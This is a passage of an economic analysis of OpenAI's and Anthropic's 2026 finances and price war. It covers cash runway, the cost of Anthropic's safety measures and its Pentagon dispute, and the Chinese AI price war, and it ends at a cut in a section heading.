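The table shows both companies' results for the first three quarters of 2026. The main sources are Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). OpenAI's first-quarter revenue comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and Anthropic's comes from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Some adjusted results are calculated from reported margins.

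| Billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating result | about −7.0 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Anthropic's adjusted operating result | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI's operating result | not public | not public | −13.5 |
| Anthropic's operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

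The revenue rows are not quite comparable. Anthropic includes all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This probably makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, because nearly half of it comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's first-quarter loss may also use a different definition from the later ones.

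Anthropic had a positive adjusted margin of 15% in the third quarter and an operating loss in the same three months. Both figures are correct, because the adjusted result leaves out employees' pay in shares and charitable donations that the company makes without using cash:

adjusted operating profit − pay in shares and non-cash donations = operating result

$2.5 billion − $3.1 billion = −$0.6 billion

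Pay in shares costs the owners part of their stake in the company, but it does not use up cash. The adjusted result is therefore more useful than the operating result for judging which company would run out of money first. It still differs from cash flow, which also depends on when bills fall due and how much equipment the company buys. OpenAI's adjusted loss for the quarter also excluded pay in shares, so it was smaller than its operating loss, but at $10.9 billion it was still larger than the company's revenue.

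Anthropic's return to an operating loss had more to do with buying computing power than with cutting prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, traces the loss to about $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice. Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz had attributed the weaker quarter partly to customers' dislike of several recent Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, so price was not the only change.

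Anthropic's largest risk is its computing contracts. A November 2 amendment to its prospectus put its total computing and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $630 billion mentioned earlier covered seven large contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total.

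OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so no comparable list of its contracts is public. The closest substitute is a July presentation in which OpenAI expected that from 2026 to 2030 it would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in.

### How long the money would last

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. These figures come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), which takes them from The Information, which cited people familiar with the company's finances.

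The company does not publish its cash balance, but a rough estimate is possible. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round early in 2026 and has secured $11 billion of another. If investors have paid all of this in and the company began the year with nothing, it will end 2026 with

$122 billion + $11 billion − $45 billion = $88 billion

At $45 billion a year, that would last about two years, or longer if OpenAI had money left over from 2025. But investors sometimes pay for a round this large in instalments, and if half of the $122 billion had not yet arrived, OpenAI would have only $27 billion.

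The forecast for 2027 also depends on revenue tripling from $35 billion to $105 billion. That revenue and a cash burn of $40 billion imply spending of about $145 billion. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and OpenAI spent as much as planned, it would burn about $75 billion.

Anthropic was not burning cash in the first half of 2026. By Tully's calculation, it had about $3.45 billion left after paying for equipment. That could change if sales disappointed. If Anthropic had to pay the $70 billion that falls due over the next year, plus $15 billion for everything else (about four times its non-computing spending in the second quarter), it would burn $17 billion with revenue at its third-quarter level of $68 billion a year, and $51 billion if revenue fell to half that.

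| Company and assumption | Cash | Cash burn per year | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all funding received | $88 billion | $45 billion | 2.0 years |
| OpenAI, half of the large round still unpaid | $27 billion | $45 billion | 7 months |
| OpenAI, revenue doubles instead of tripling | $88 billion | $75 billion | 1.2 years |
| Anthropic, revenue stops growing | $122 billion | $17 billion | 7.2 years |
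| Anthropic, revenue halves | $122 billion | $51 billion | 2.4 years |
| Anthropic, revenue halves, with $100 billion from its listing | $222 billion | $51 billion | 4.4 years |

Anthropic has the longer runway in most of these comparisons, but its rows are less reliable than they look. More than $825 billion of its commitments falls due after the first year. Spread over ten years, that would average over $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. To stay solvent, the company therefore needs to keep growing, or to resell or cancel some of the capacity. The estimate for OpenAI could also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because nobody outside the company knows how much cash it has.

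### Raising money while AI shares fell

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn, just as both developers were asking investors for money. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then lowered the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time to decide. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that one financial adviser had found no wealthy clients who were interested. OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing until 2027. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

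Anthropic went ahead with its listing, but at a lower valuation than the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion expected in October. In mid-November it was asking for $70 to $78 a share, and demand was strong enough for it to charge $83 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50 and fell to around $95 by the afternoon (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). By early December the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, slightly less than at the offer price.

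Anthropic's listing was the largest in history. The offering comprised 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), which at $83 each comes to about $93.5 billion, and a private sale at the same time took the total above $100 billion. Some of this may have gone to existing shareholders, because the prospectus allowed them to sell in the same offering and keep the proceeds. The $222 billion in the runway table is therefore an upper estimate.

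The fall in share prices made it more expensive for both companies to raise money, but both could still raise it. OpenAI's difficulty is mainly the price at which it can sell shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $20 billion of new shares would be about 1.6% of the company. If OpenAI accepted a valuation of $800 billion, it could raise $60 billion by giving up about 7%, assuming it found buyers. Existing shareholders would dislike that, but the money would keep the company operating for more than a year longer.

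The market's fall explains only part of the difference between the two companies. OpenAI also had troubles of its own. For example, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an October estimate of OpenAI's yearly revenue was $20 billion lower than the one the company had given investors a month before. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

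### How well a war of attrition fits

The price war fits parts of the theory. OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in, and it depends on investors who judge it partly against Anthropic. Customers can switch easily, so each company's prices limit what the other can charge. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending, told Nolan (2026, *What AI slowdown?*) that the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from their models.

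But in the basic model, both firms lose money until one leaves, and Anthropic does not seem to be losing cash. Judging by its results so far, it could share the market indefinitely, so OpenAI would gain little by waiting for it to leave.

The market is also growing quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $18.3 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third, a rise of 47% during a period of price cuts. Use also grew at Vercel, a company that routes customers' requests to many different models. According to figures Woolf cites, the average price per token there had fallen to 43% of its April level by October, but total spending had risen, so customers must have been using more than 2.3 times as many tokens. When lower prices increase use this much, a company may cut them to sell more, whether or not it expects a rival to quit.

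Driving out a rival would also bring less profit than in the two-firm model. If either OpenAI or Anthropic stopped developing models, the other would still face Google, Meta and the Chinese developers, and would have trouble raising prices much. Google can pay for its models with profits from other businesses, so neither company can expect to outlast it.

The contest also differs from the long-purse theory, in which the richer firm starts the price war to exhaust the poorer one. In 2026 OpenAI made the deepest cuts, although its finances were weaker. It seems to have had good reasons. Its revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, and Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), credits lower prices along with new models and more work on AI agents. If OpenAI's forecasts are right, its cash burn will fall from $1.29 per dollar of revenue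 in 2026 to 38 cents in 2027. OpenAI plans to grow out of its losses, and it could succeed with Anthropic still in the market. Faster growth can also persuade investors to put in more money, as it did with Uber. This has not worked as well for OpenAI so far, and its funding round was still open in December.

If growth disappoints, the contest could start to look more like a war of attrition. Anthropic would have to pay for computing capacity it could not fill, and both companies would have a reason to sell spare capacity at almost any price above the cost of running it. OpenAI would then need new money at the same time as Anthropic, from investors who had just seen both companies miss their targets.

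### What the contest shows about safety spending

Both companies pay for safety, so the price war is not a contest between a careful firm and a careless one. OpenAI has not published a total that would show which company pays more.

Safety spending is also too small to explain why their finances differ. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $12.9 billion larger than Anthropic's. If OpenAI had spent $1 billion, a tenth of its revenue, on safety and Anthropic had spent nothing, that would account for less than a tenth of the gap. If Anthropic spent more, the extra spending did not stop it from ending the quarter in a far stronger position, but this does not mean that the spending helped.

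Neither company has left the market, so any selection so far could only have come through changes in market share. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from about 45% in the first quarter to 63% in the second, before the big price cuts, and was still 63% in the third. The price war may have stopped Anthropic from gaining more, but it had not yet raised OpenAI's share. A quarter is a short time for customers to respond, especially to prices that changed in its last nine days.

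There is even less evidence on adaptation. Anthropic called its alignment testing of Opus 5.5, which checks whether the model behaves as the company intends, its most rigorous so far. It also gave Opus 5.5 the same level of protection against misuse in hacking and biology as the more expensive Fable 5.1. This suggests that Anthropic did not drop safeguards to lower the price, though the account comes from the company itself and includes no costs. About ten days before these releases, the chief executives of both companies had called for the industry to jointly slow the development of the most advanced models. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not do most of this alone.

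## Anthropic: what its safety measures cost and what they earn

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its total spending on safety. Anthropic's is easier to estimate, because the company has measured the running cost of one of its main safeguards and its prospectus shows how that cost compares with the rest of the business.

### Filters against misuse

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each filter is an AI model that classifies text as harmless or harmful. It is trained on examples that Anthropic generates from a written list of rules, called a constitution. Under these rules, Claude may explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to get restricted ones.

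The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The filters raised the computing power needed to answer a request by 23.7% and Claude's refusal rate in everyday use by 0.38 percentage points. In one test, they wrongly blocked 26% of hard chemistry questions but only 1.5% of easier ones, so a research chemist had much more reason to switch to a rival than a programmer did.

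Within about a year, Anthropic had made the filters much cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. The first check on each exchange needs almost no extra computing power because it reuses calculations that the main model makes anyway, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more demanding classifier. If that second check added 50% to the cost of an exchange and one exchange in fifty needed it, the average cost would rise by only 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper, reports that the new system needs a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that ran the demanding check on everything. This is the kind of research Paul Christiano had in mind when he proposed reducing the safety tax instead of persuading developers to accept it.

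The table compares the cost of the filters with the price cuts of 2026. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent about 48 cents of each dollar of sales on computing. Some of that went to training, which does not use these filters, so the first two rows are upper estimates.

| Change | Effect per dollar of sales |
|---|---|
| Successor filters | Cost rises by half a cent |
| 2025 filters | Cost rises by 11 cents |
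| Coding job on Opus 5.5 instead of Opus 5 | Price falls by 50 cents |
| OpenAI's July price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna | Price falls by 80 cents |

The 2025 filters would have cost Anthropic about a quarter of its estimated 44% gross margin, a serious handicap against a rival without filters. Their successor costs about a hundredth of that margin. A developer that could not afford the new filters would be in financial trouble even without them.

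The 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, an older model, and covers only weapons. Anthropic has given no comparable figure for the protections against hacking on its newest models. Those may cost more, because ordinary programming is harder to distinguish from hacking than chemistry homework is from weapon-making.

Testing the filters cost little by comparison. For the 2025 version, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break an early prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours trying. At an assumed $200 an hour, that time would cost less than $1 million. A 1% increase in Anthropic's total computing costs for the second quarter would be $56 million.

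### Staff, research and delays

Safety staff probably cost Anthropic more than its filters do, but the company does not say how many it employs. In the survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked developers roughly how many technical staff were on each safety research team. Five companies replied, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). Anthropic and OpenAI described their teams' work but left out the headcount.

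A rough estimate of Anthropic's safety spending is still possible. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Nolan. Their pay in shares in the second quarter was at most about $0.9 million per person, annualized, so with salaries an employee may cost around $1.5 million a year. If between 5% and 15% of the staff work mainly on safety, they cost between $0.4 billion and $1.2 billion a year. Safety research also needs computing power, and 1% to 5% of Anthropic's total would cost another $0.2 billion to $1.1 billion a year. Both percentage ranges are guesses, and they affect the final estimate more than anything Anthropic has measured.

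Figures for rivals are no better. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, promised in March 2026 to spend at least $1 billion within a year. A main focus is AI resilience, which includes safety research and independent testing. But the money also covers other causes and comes from the foundation, so it is weak evidence of the company's own safety budget. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

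The index grades companies on what they do, not what they spend. Seven outside experts judged nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On the underlying 0-to-4.3 scale, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and xAI 0.65.

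If grades reflect spending at all, Anthropic pays a much larger safety tax than xAI but perhaps only a slightly larger one than OpenAI. In a price war, the tax puts a developer at a disadvantage only by the amount it exceeds what rivals pay. If Anthropic's safety tax were $3 billion a year and OpenAI's $2 billion, Anthropic's disadvantage would be $1 billion a year.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April and released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, in June. If selling Mythos in those two months would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay cost Anthropic about $0.8 billion in revenue and $0.3 billion in gross profit, at the second quarter's rate. The loss could be close to zero if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve more customers. It was so short of computing power that it bought about $5 billion of it at short notice in the third quarter.

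Some delays have causes other than a developer's own safety measures. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds despite Anthropic's safeguards, and the government later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has also refused business for the sake of safety. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded it a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He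 met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon's demand rests on the view that the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. A military that builds Claude into its systems has reason to worry if the supplier can object to a lawful order. Anthropic believes that a company may decline to sell a particular service, and that declining does not make it a security threat. An ordinary customer who disliked Anthropic's terms would buy from someone else, but the Pentagon also restricted what its contractors could use.

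On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which the company had challenged. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) describes the ruling as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

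On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's arguments that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also says the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation. The D.C. Circuit had not responded by mid-October.

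The lost contract, at $100 million a year, was worth only about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue at the second quarter's annual rate of $46 billion. The larger risk is that other customers leave. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, even for non-military work. The technology trade association CCIA criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk.

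Nobody has published a figure for the customers Anthropic lost. If contractors that provide 3% of its revenue left, it would lose $1.4 billion in sales and about $0.6 billion in gross profit each year. The company still grew after the designation, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter after it. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. It might also have won customers who admired its refusal, but total revenue doesn't show either effect.

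### Customers who break the rules

Refusing business from customers who violate its usage policies could cost Anthropic more than the Pentagon dispute. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were violating those policies. At the second quarter's rate, that is $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion a year in sales, and $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion in gross profit.

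This is the most that enforcing the policies could cost, and the real figure is probably much lower. Anthropic collected this revenue before it found the violations, and loses income only after it cuts a customer off. The policies also prohibit ordinary abuse such as fraud, which most suppliers would refuse to serve. And while Anthropic is short of chips, it can sell the computing power it saves to other customers. Turning customers away would cost more in a slump, when Anthropic would have spare capacity and most need the money.

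### What buyers pay for

Anthropic has long argued that safety helps it sell to businesses, which want a supplier they can trust. The argument is plausible, but "trust" can mean several things. A bank choosing a model wants correct answers (quality) and a service that does not go down in the middle of the day (reliability). It also wants a model that does not leak its records, which is a kind of safety that protects the buyer rather than third parties.

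There seems to be no reliable published estimate of how much more businesses would pay for a frontier model because its developer has a better safety record. Researchers could estimate this by offering purchasing managers pairs of models that differ only in price and in their developers' safety records. If half the managers still chose the model with the better record when it cost 5% more, the typical buyer would value that record at about 5% of the price. Researchers could ask separately about protection for the buyer and protection for everyone else. This experiment would be more informative than asking buyers whether safety matters to them, because most would say yes when the answer didn't commit them to paying more, and many would be thinking of data security.

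Revenue growth is only a crude test of whether buyers reward safety. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers lowered OpenAI's safety grade from C+ to C and left Anthropic's unchanged. In the quarter that followed, both companies' revenue rose by nearly half. This gives no sign that buyers reward small differences in safety, but it does not show that they ignore safety, because perhaps few purchasing managers read the index and both companies changed their prices and models in the same months.

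Model quality seems to have mattered more, judging by the reasons already given for Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention on Anthropic's Fable models. If the company keeps customers' data partly to detect misuse, the sales it loses over data retention are also part of its safety tax.

Quality and safety also overlap, so the earnings from safety are hard to isolate even in principle. Getting a model to do what its developers intend can make it less likely to deceive people and better at following a customer's instructions. Suppose Anthropic spends $100 million on this work but would have spent $70 million of it anyway to improve the product. Only the other $30 million is a cost of safety, and only the extra sales it brings in count as earnings.

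Safety may also save Anthropic money on staff. Nolan notes that many employees joined for the safety mission, and that Anthropic warns investors that morale could fall and staff could leave if employees come to feel the company isn't living up to its values. If the mission keeps 3% of the workforce from leaving each year, and replacing each person would cost $1 million, it saves about $160 million a year, which would cover much of the cost of running the filters.

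### Who could make Anthropic spend less

A positive net tax can last if the people who control a company are willing to pay it. Besides the public benefit status and the founders' 50.1% of the vote described earlier, Anthropic has a third safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has more direct power over the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and, according to Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

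Public investors get ordinary shares with one vote each, and many of Anthropic's business partners hold shares with no vote. An investor who bought every ordinary share would still have less than half the vote on most matters and could not choose most of the directors.

Critics object that these rules protect the founders better than they protect safety. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them, and that the trust would run Anthropic only once enough founders had left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety one. Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, so safety is only part of their job.

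The duty to balance profit against the public benefit is also loose. It sets no minimum safety budget, so founders who sincerely believed Anthropic had to stay ahead of less careful rivals could cut safety spending and call that the public benefit. The rules make selection less likely, because investors cannot easily close or sell the company over its safety costs. The rules do much less to prevent adaptation, in which the founders themselves cut safety spending.

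Still, the structure is stronger than most. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, the best grade among the nine companies, while OpenAI got a C. Investors did not seem to mind the structure much, since they paid more than the target price for Anthropic's shares in November.

### Adding up the tax

The table combines these estimates, using annualized second-quarter figures of $46 billion for revenue and $22 billion for computing costs. It shows refused business and delay as lost gross profit rather than lost revenue, because Anthropic avoids the cost of serving those customers.

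| Billions of dollars a year | Low | High | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1% to 2% of computing costs |
| Safety staff | 0.4 | 1.2 | 5% to 15% of employees |
| Computing for safety research | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1% to 5% of computing costs |
| Delayed releases | 0.0 | 0.3 | Up to 10% of two months' revenue |
| Pentagon dispute | 0.0 | 0.7 | The contract alone, or also contractors providing 3% of revenue |
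| Customers who break the rules | 0.0 | 1.4 | Capacity resold, or 7% of revenue lost |
| **Safety tax** | **0.8** | **5.1** | |

These safety costs total about 2% to 11% of revenue. That excludes any general ability a model loses through safety training, which has no good dollar estimate. Part of the total pays for things Anthropic would want anyway, and OpenAI has many of the same costs.

Whether the net tax is positive depends on how many sales safety brings in. At a gross margin of 44%, Anthropic would need to earn 4% of its revenue from customers who chose it for safety to cover the low estimate, and 25% to cover the high one. The second seems too much, given how quickly customers responded to better and cheaper models. The first is quite possible. Taking a tax of $3 billion, near the middle of the range, and supposing that safety decides 5% of sales:

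$3 billion − 5% × $46 billion × 0.44 = about $2 billion

That is a net tax of about 4% of revenue. If safety decided 15% of sales, the net tax would be close to zero.

Some critics think even the gross figure is small for a company that says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI spent almost $6 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, more than the high estimate of Anthropic's whole safety tax.

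Nolan reports that the warning comes from the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety, and no rival scored higher. They judged the industry's efforts to prepare for such risks "entirely inadequate".

Critics also see the Pentagon dispute as a smaller sacrifice, because Anthropic's two limits still allowed a great deal of military work. The reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When reporters asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in such a strike, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause development unilaterally.

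A harsher criticism is that the safety work is marketing. Warnings about a model's dangers also advertise its power, and a careful image appeals to banks and recruits. The refusal in February is hard to explain this way, since Anthropic risked far more than one contract and could not have known that its revenue would keep growing. But the criticism may still be right about the rest. If safety is good marketing, it pays for itself, which is also what Anthropic tells its customers. The net tax would then be negative, and a price war would give Anthropic a reason to cut only the safety work that buyers don't notice, such as research on how to keep control of much more capable models.

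On present evidence, Anthropic's safety measures most likely cost slightly more than they earn, with the difference perhaps a few per cent of revenue. Anthropic could afford that for years at its second-quarter margins, but it would be much harder if prices halved again and serving costs did not.

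## Developers that stopped competing: China's price war and the US start-ups

OpenAI and Anthropic are both still in the market, so their price war cannot show which kind of developer drops out. But some smaller companies have already stopped trying to build the most capable general models. The best known are Inflection, Adept and Character.AI in the United States, and 01.AI and Baichuan in China. The two Chinese companies stopped during a price war that began two years before the American one.

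### How DeepSeek's price spread

In May 2024 DeepSeek, then a little-known laboratory funded by a Chinese hedge fund, released its V2 model at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million tokens. That was roughly a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Larger companies followed within days. The prices below, per million tokens, come from Lim's *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (2024), KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* and Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*.

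| Date in 2024 | Developer | New price |
|---|---|---|
| May 6 | DeepSeek | V2 at 1 yuan |
| May 15 | ByteDance | Doubao Pro at 0.8 yuan |
| May 21 | Alibaba | Qwen-Long down from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| May 21, four hours later | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free |
| May 22 | Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite free, Hunyuan-Pro down 70% |
| May 22 | iFlytek | Spark Lite free, its best model at 21 yuan |

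The price cut lowered the monthly bill from 20,000 yuan to 500 yuan for a business that sent Qwen-Long a billion tokens a month. However, the free models were small, and companies kept charging for their best models.

Liang said that DeepSeek's price left a small profit, and that he had not expected larger companies to match it because their models cost much more to run. He is a competitor and may be wrong about their costs, but the evidence about DeepSeek's own costs is good. The company had redesigned part of its model to use 5–13% of the usual memory. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites figures that DeepSeek published in February 2025 for R1, a later model. At list prices, a day's use would bring in $562,027, which was 545% more than the roughly $87,000 it cost to serve.

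So the same price could be profitable for DeepSeek and a loss for the companies that matched it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu could cover such losses from their other businesses, but start-ups that relied on investors' money and sold access to their own models could not.

### The six "AI tigers"

The six start-ups that looked most exposed were Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. The Chinese press called them the AI tigers. When asked in July 2024 how things would end for them, Liang said, "Two or three may survive."

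Four were still building general models in June 2026, according to a South Korean report by 배 (2026), in *[즈푸vs미니맥스] ④'6대 신흥기업' AI LLM 지형도 재편*. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, and MiniMax the next day. Both had found customers who cared about more than the price of a token. Zhipu installs its models on the computers of Chinese companies and government bodies, while MiniMax sells companion chatbots and video tools to consumers, mostly abroad. Wallstreetcn's *海外研究员眼中的中国AI* reports that Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025 to 724 million yuan (about $100 million), with a gross margin of 41%, but that its net loss also grew by 60%.

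Moonshot makes Kimi K3, a model that customers around the world use. It has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to a Chinese report cited in Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. StepFun puts its models into phones and cars and was preparing a listing in June. It raised more than 20 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026, about 40 times its 2025 revenue, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). StepFun has survived because investors keep funding it, and it could fail if they stop.

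The other two, 01.AI and Baichuan, changed their business. In January 2025 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said the company would stop training very large models because only the technology giants could afford to continue. Much of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and 01.AI now builds applications for particular industries. Baichuan turned to medicine in 2025 after its founder decided it had taken on too many projects. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, still counts Baichuan among the companies with their own models, so it left the general market but did not stop training models.

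The price cuts do not fully explain either decision. Baichuan finished raising 5 billion yuan in July 2024, two months after the cuts, so they had not driven away its investors. 01.AI announced its retreat about two weeks after DeepSeek released V3, a stronger model that anyone could download. By then, a start-up that spent heavily on training a model risked ending up with one no better than a free one. DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026) also attributes the tigers' separate paths to the shock from DeepSeek.

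The developers that remained still faced new competitors after others withdrew. The phone and car maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the market in June 2026, and its model was among OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. Both companies had profits from other businesses to spend. McGee's objection to predatory pricing, that new firms enter once the old ones have gone, fits this market well.

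### Rules against selling below cost

Chinese law is stricter on paper than the American test described earlier. Since 1998 the Price Law has prohibited companies from selling below cost to push out competitors, without requiring proof that the seller could recoup the loss. Regulators have recently tried to use such rules against what officials call "involution", competition so fierce that nobody gains from it.

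The best-known reform is the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which the legislature passed on June 27, 2025, and which took effect on October 15, according to the market regulator (市场监管总局, 2026). Its new clause on below-cost sales covers platforms that force their merchants to sell at a loss, such as a delivery app that makes restaurants fund its discounts. The clause hardly affects AI prices, because a developer that sells tokens below cost is discounting its own product.

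On February 13, 2026, China's market regulator also summoned seven internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's Douyin, and told them to curb aggressive promotions (Cheng (2026), in *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*). New compliance rules issued around the same time targeted below-cost pricing, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). Authorities handled 11,465 cases of unfair competition in the first half of the year, according to 陈 (2026), in *市场监管总局整治低价乱象，上半年查办不正当竞争案超万件*. The article highlights false advertising and attacks on rivals' reputations among these cases, but not low prices, and reports that officials were still rewriting the rules on dumping.

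In September the government explained how to calculate the cost below which a price is too low, though its notice covers key industrial products, not AI. Investigators should use the company's own cost or, if they cannot work that out, the industry average with some allowance below it (Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026)). The choice would matter a great deal if regulators extended the method to AI. Suppose a developer spends 0.8 yuan to serve a million tokens, charges 1 yuan, and has competitors whose average cost is 3 yuan. The developer makes a profit, but investigators who used the industry average would find that it was dumping, so a rule meant to stop subsidies could punish the most efficient company.

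None of this visibly restrained AI prices. Four months after the summons, developers started another round of cuts. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Xiaomi cut one model's price by 99%, Tencent cut another's by nearly 70%, and MiniMax and Alibaba offered new models at half price.

Average prices nevertheless rose, from 12.2 yuan per million output tokens in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to 钟 (2026) in *大模型Token定价权之争白热化*. Part of the increase comes from new and more capable models, such as Kimi K3 at 100 yuan. Goldman Sachs attributes the change to strong demand and a shortage of computing power. On August 17 even DeepSeek raised the peak-time output price of its V4-Pro model from 6 yuan to 27. By then, Chinese models had drawn enough Western customers to push down American prices, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI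 rivals gain ground* (2026) describes.

The shortage explains China's price rises better than a war of attrition does. In a war of attrition, prices rise because rivals have left, but companies were still entering the Chinese market when prices rose. Zhipu raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter, and use of its models still grew fourfold.

### A safety cost that every Chinese developer pays

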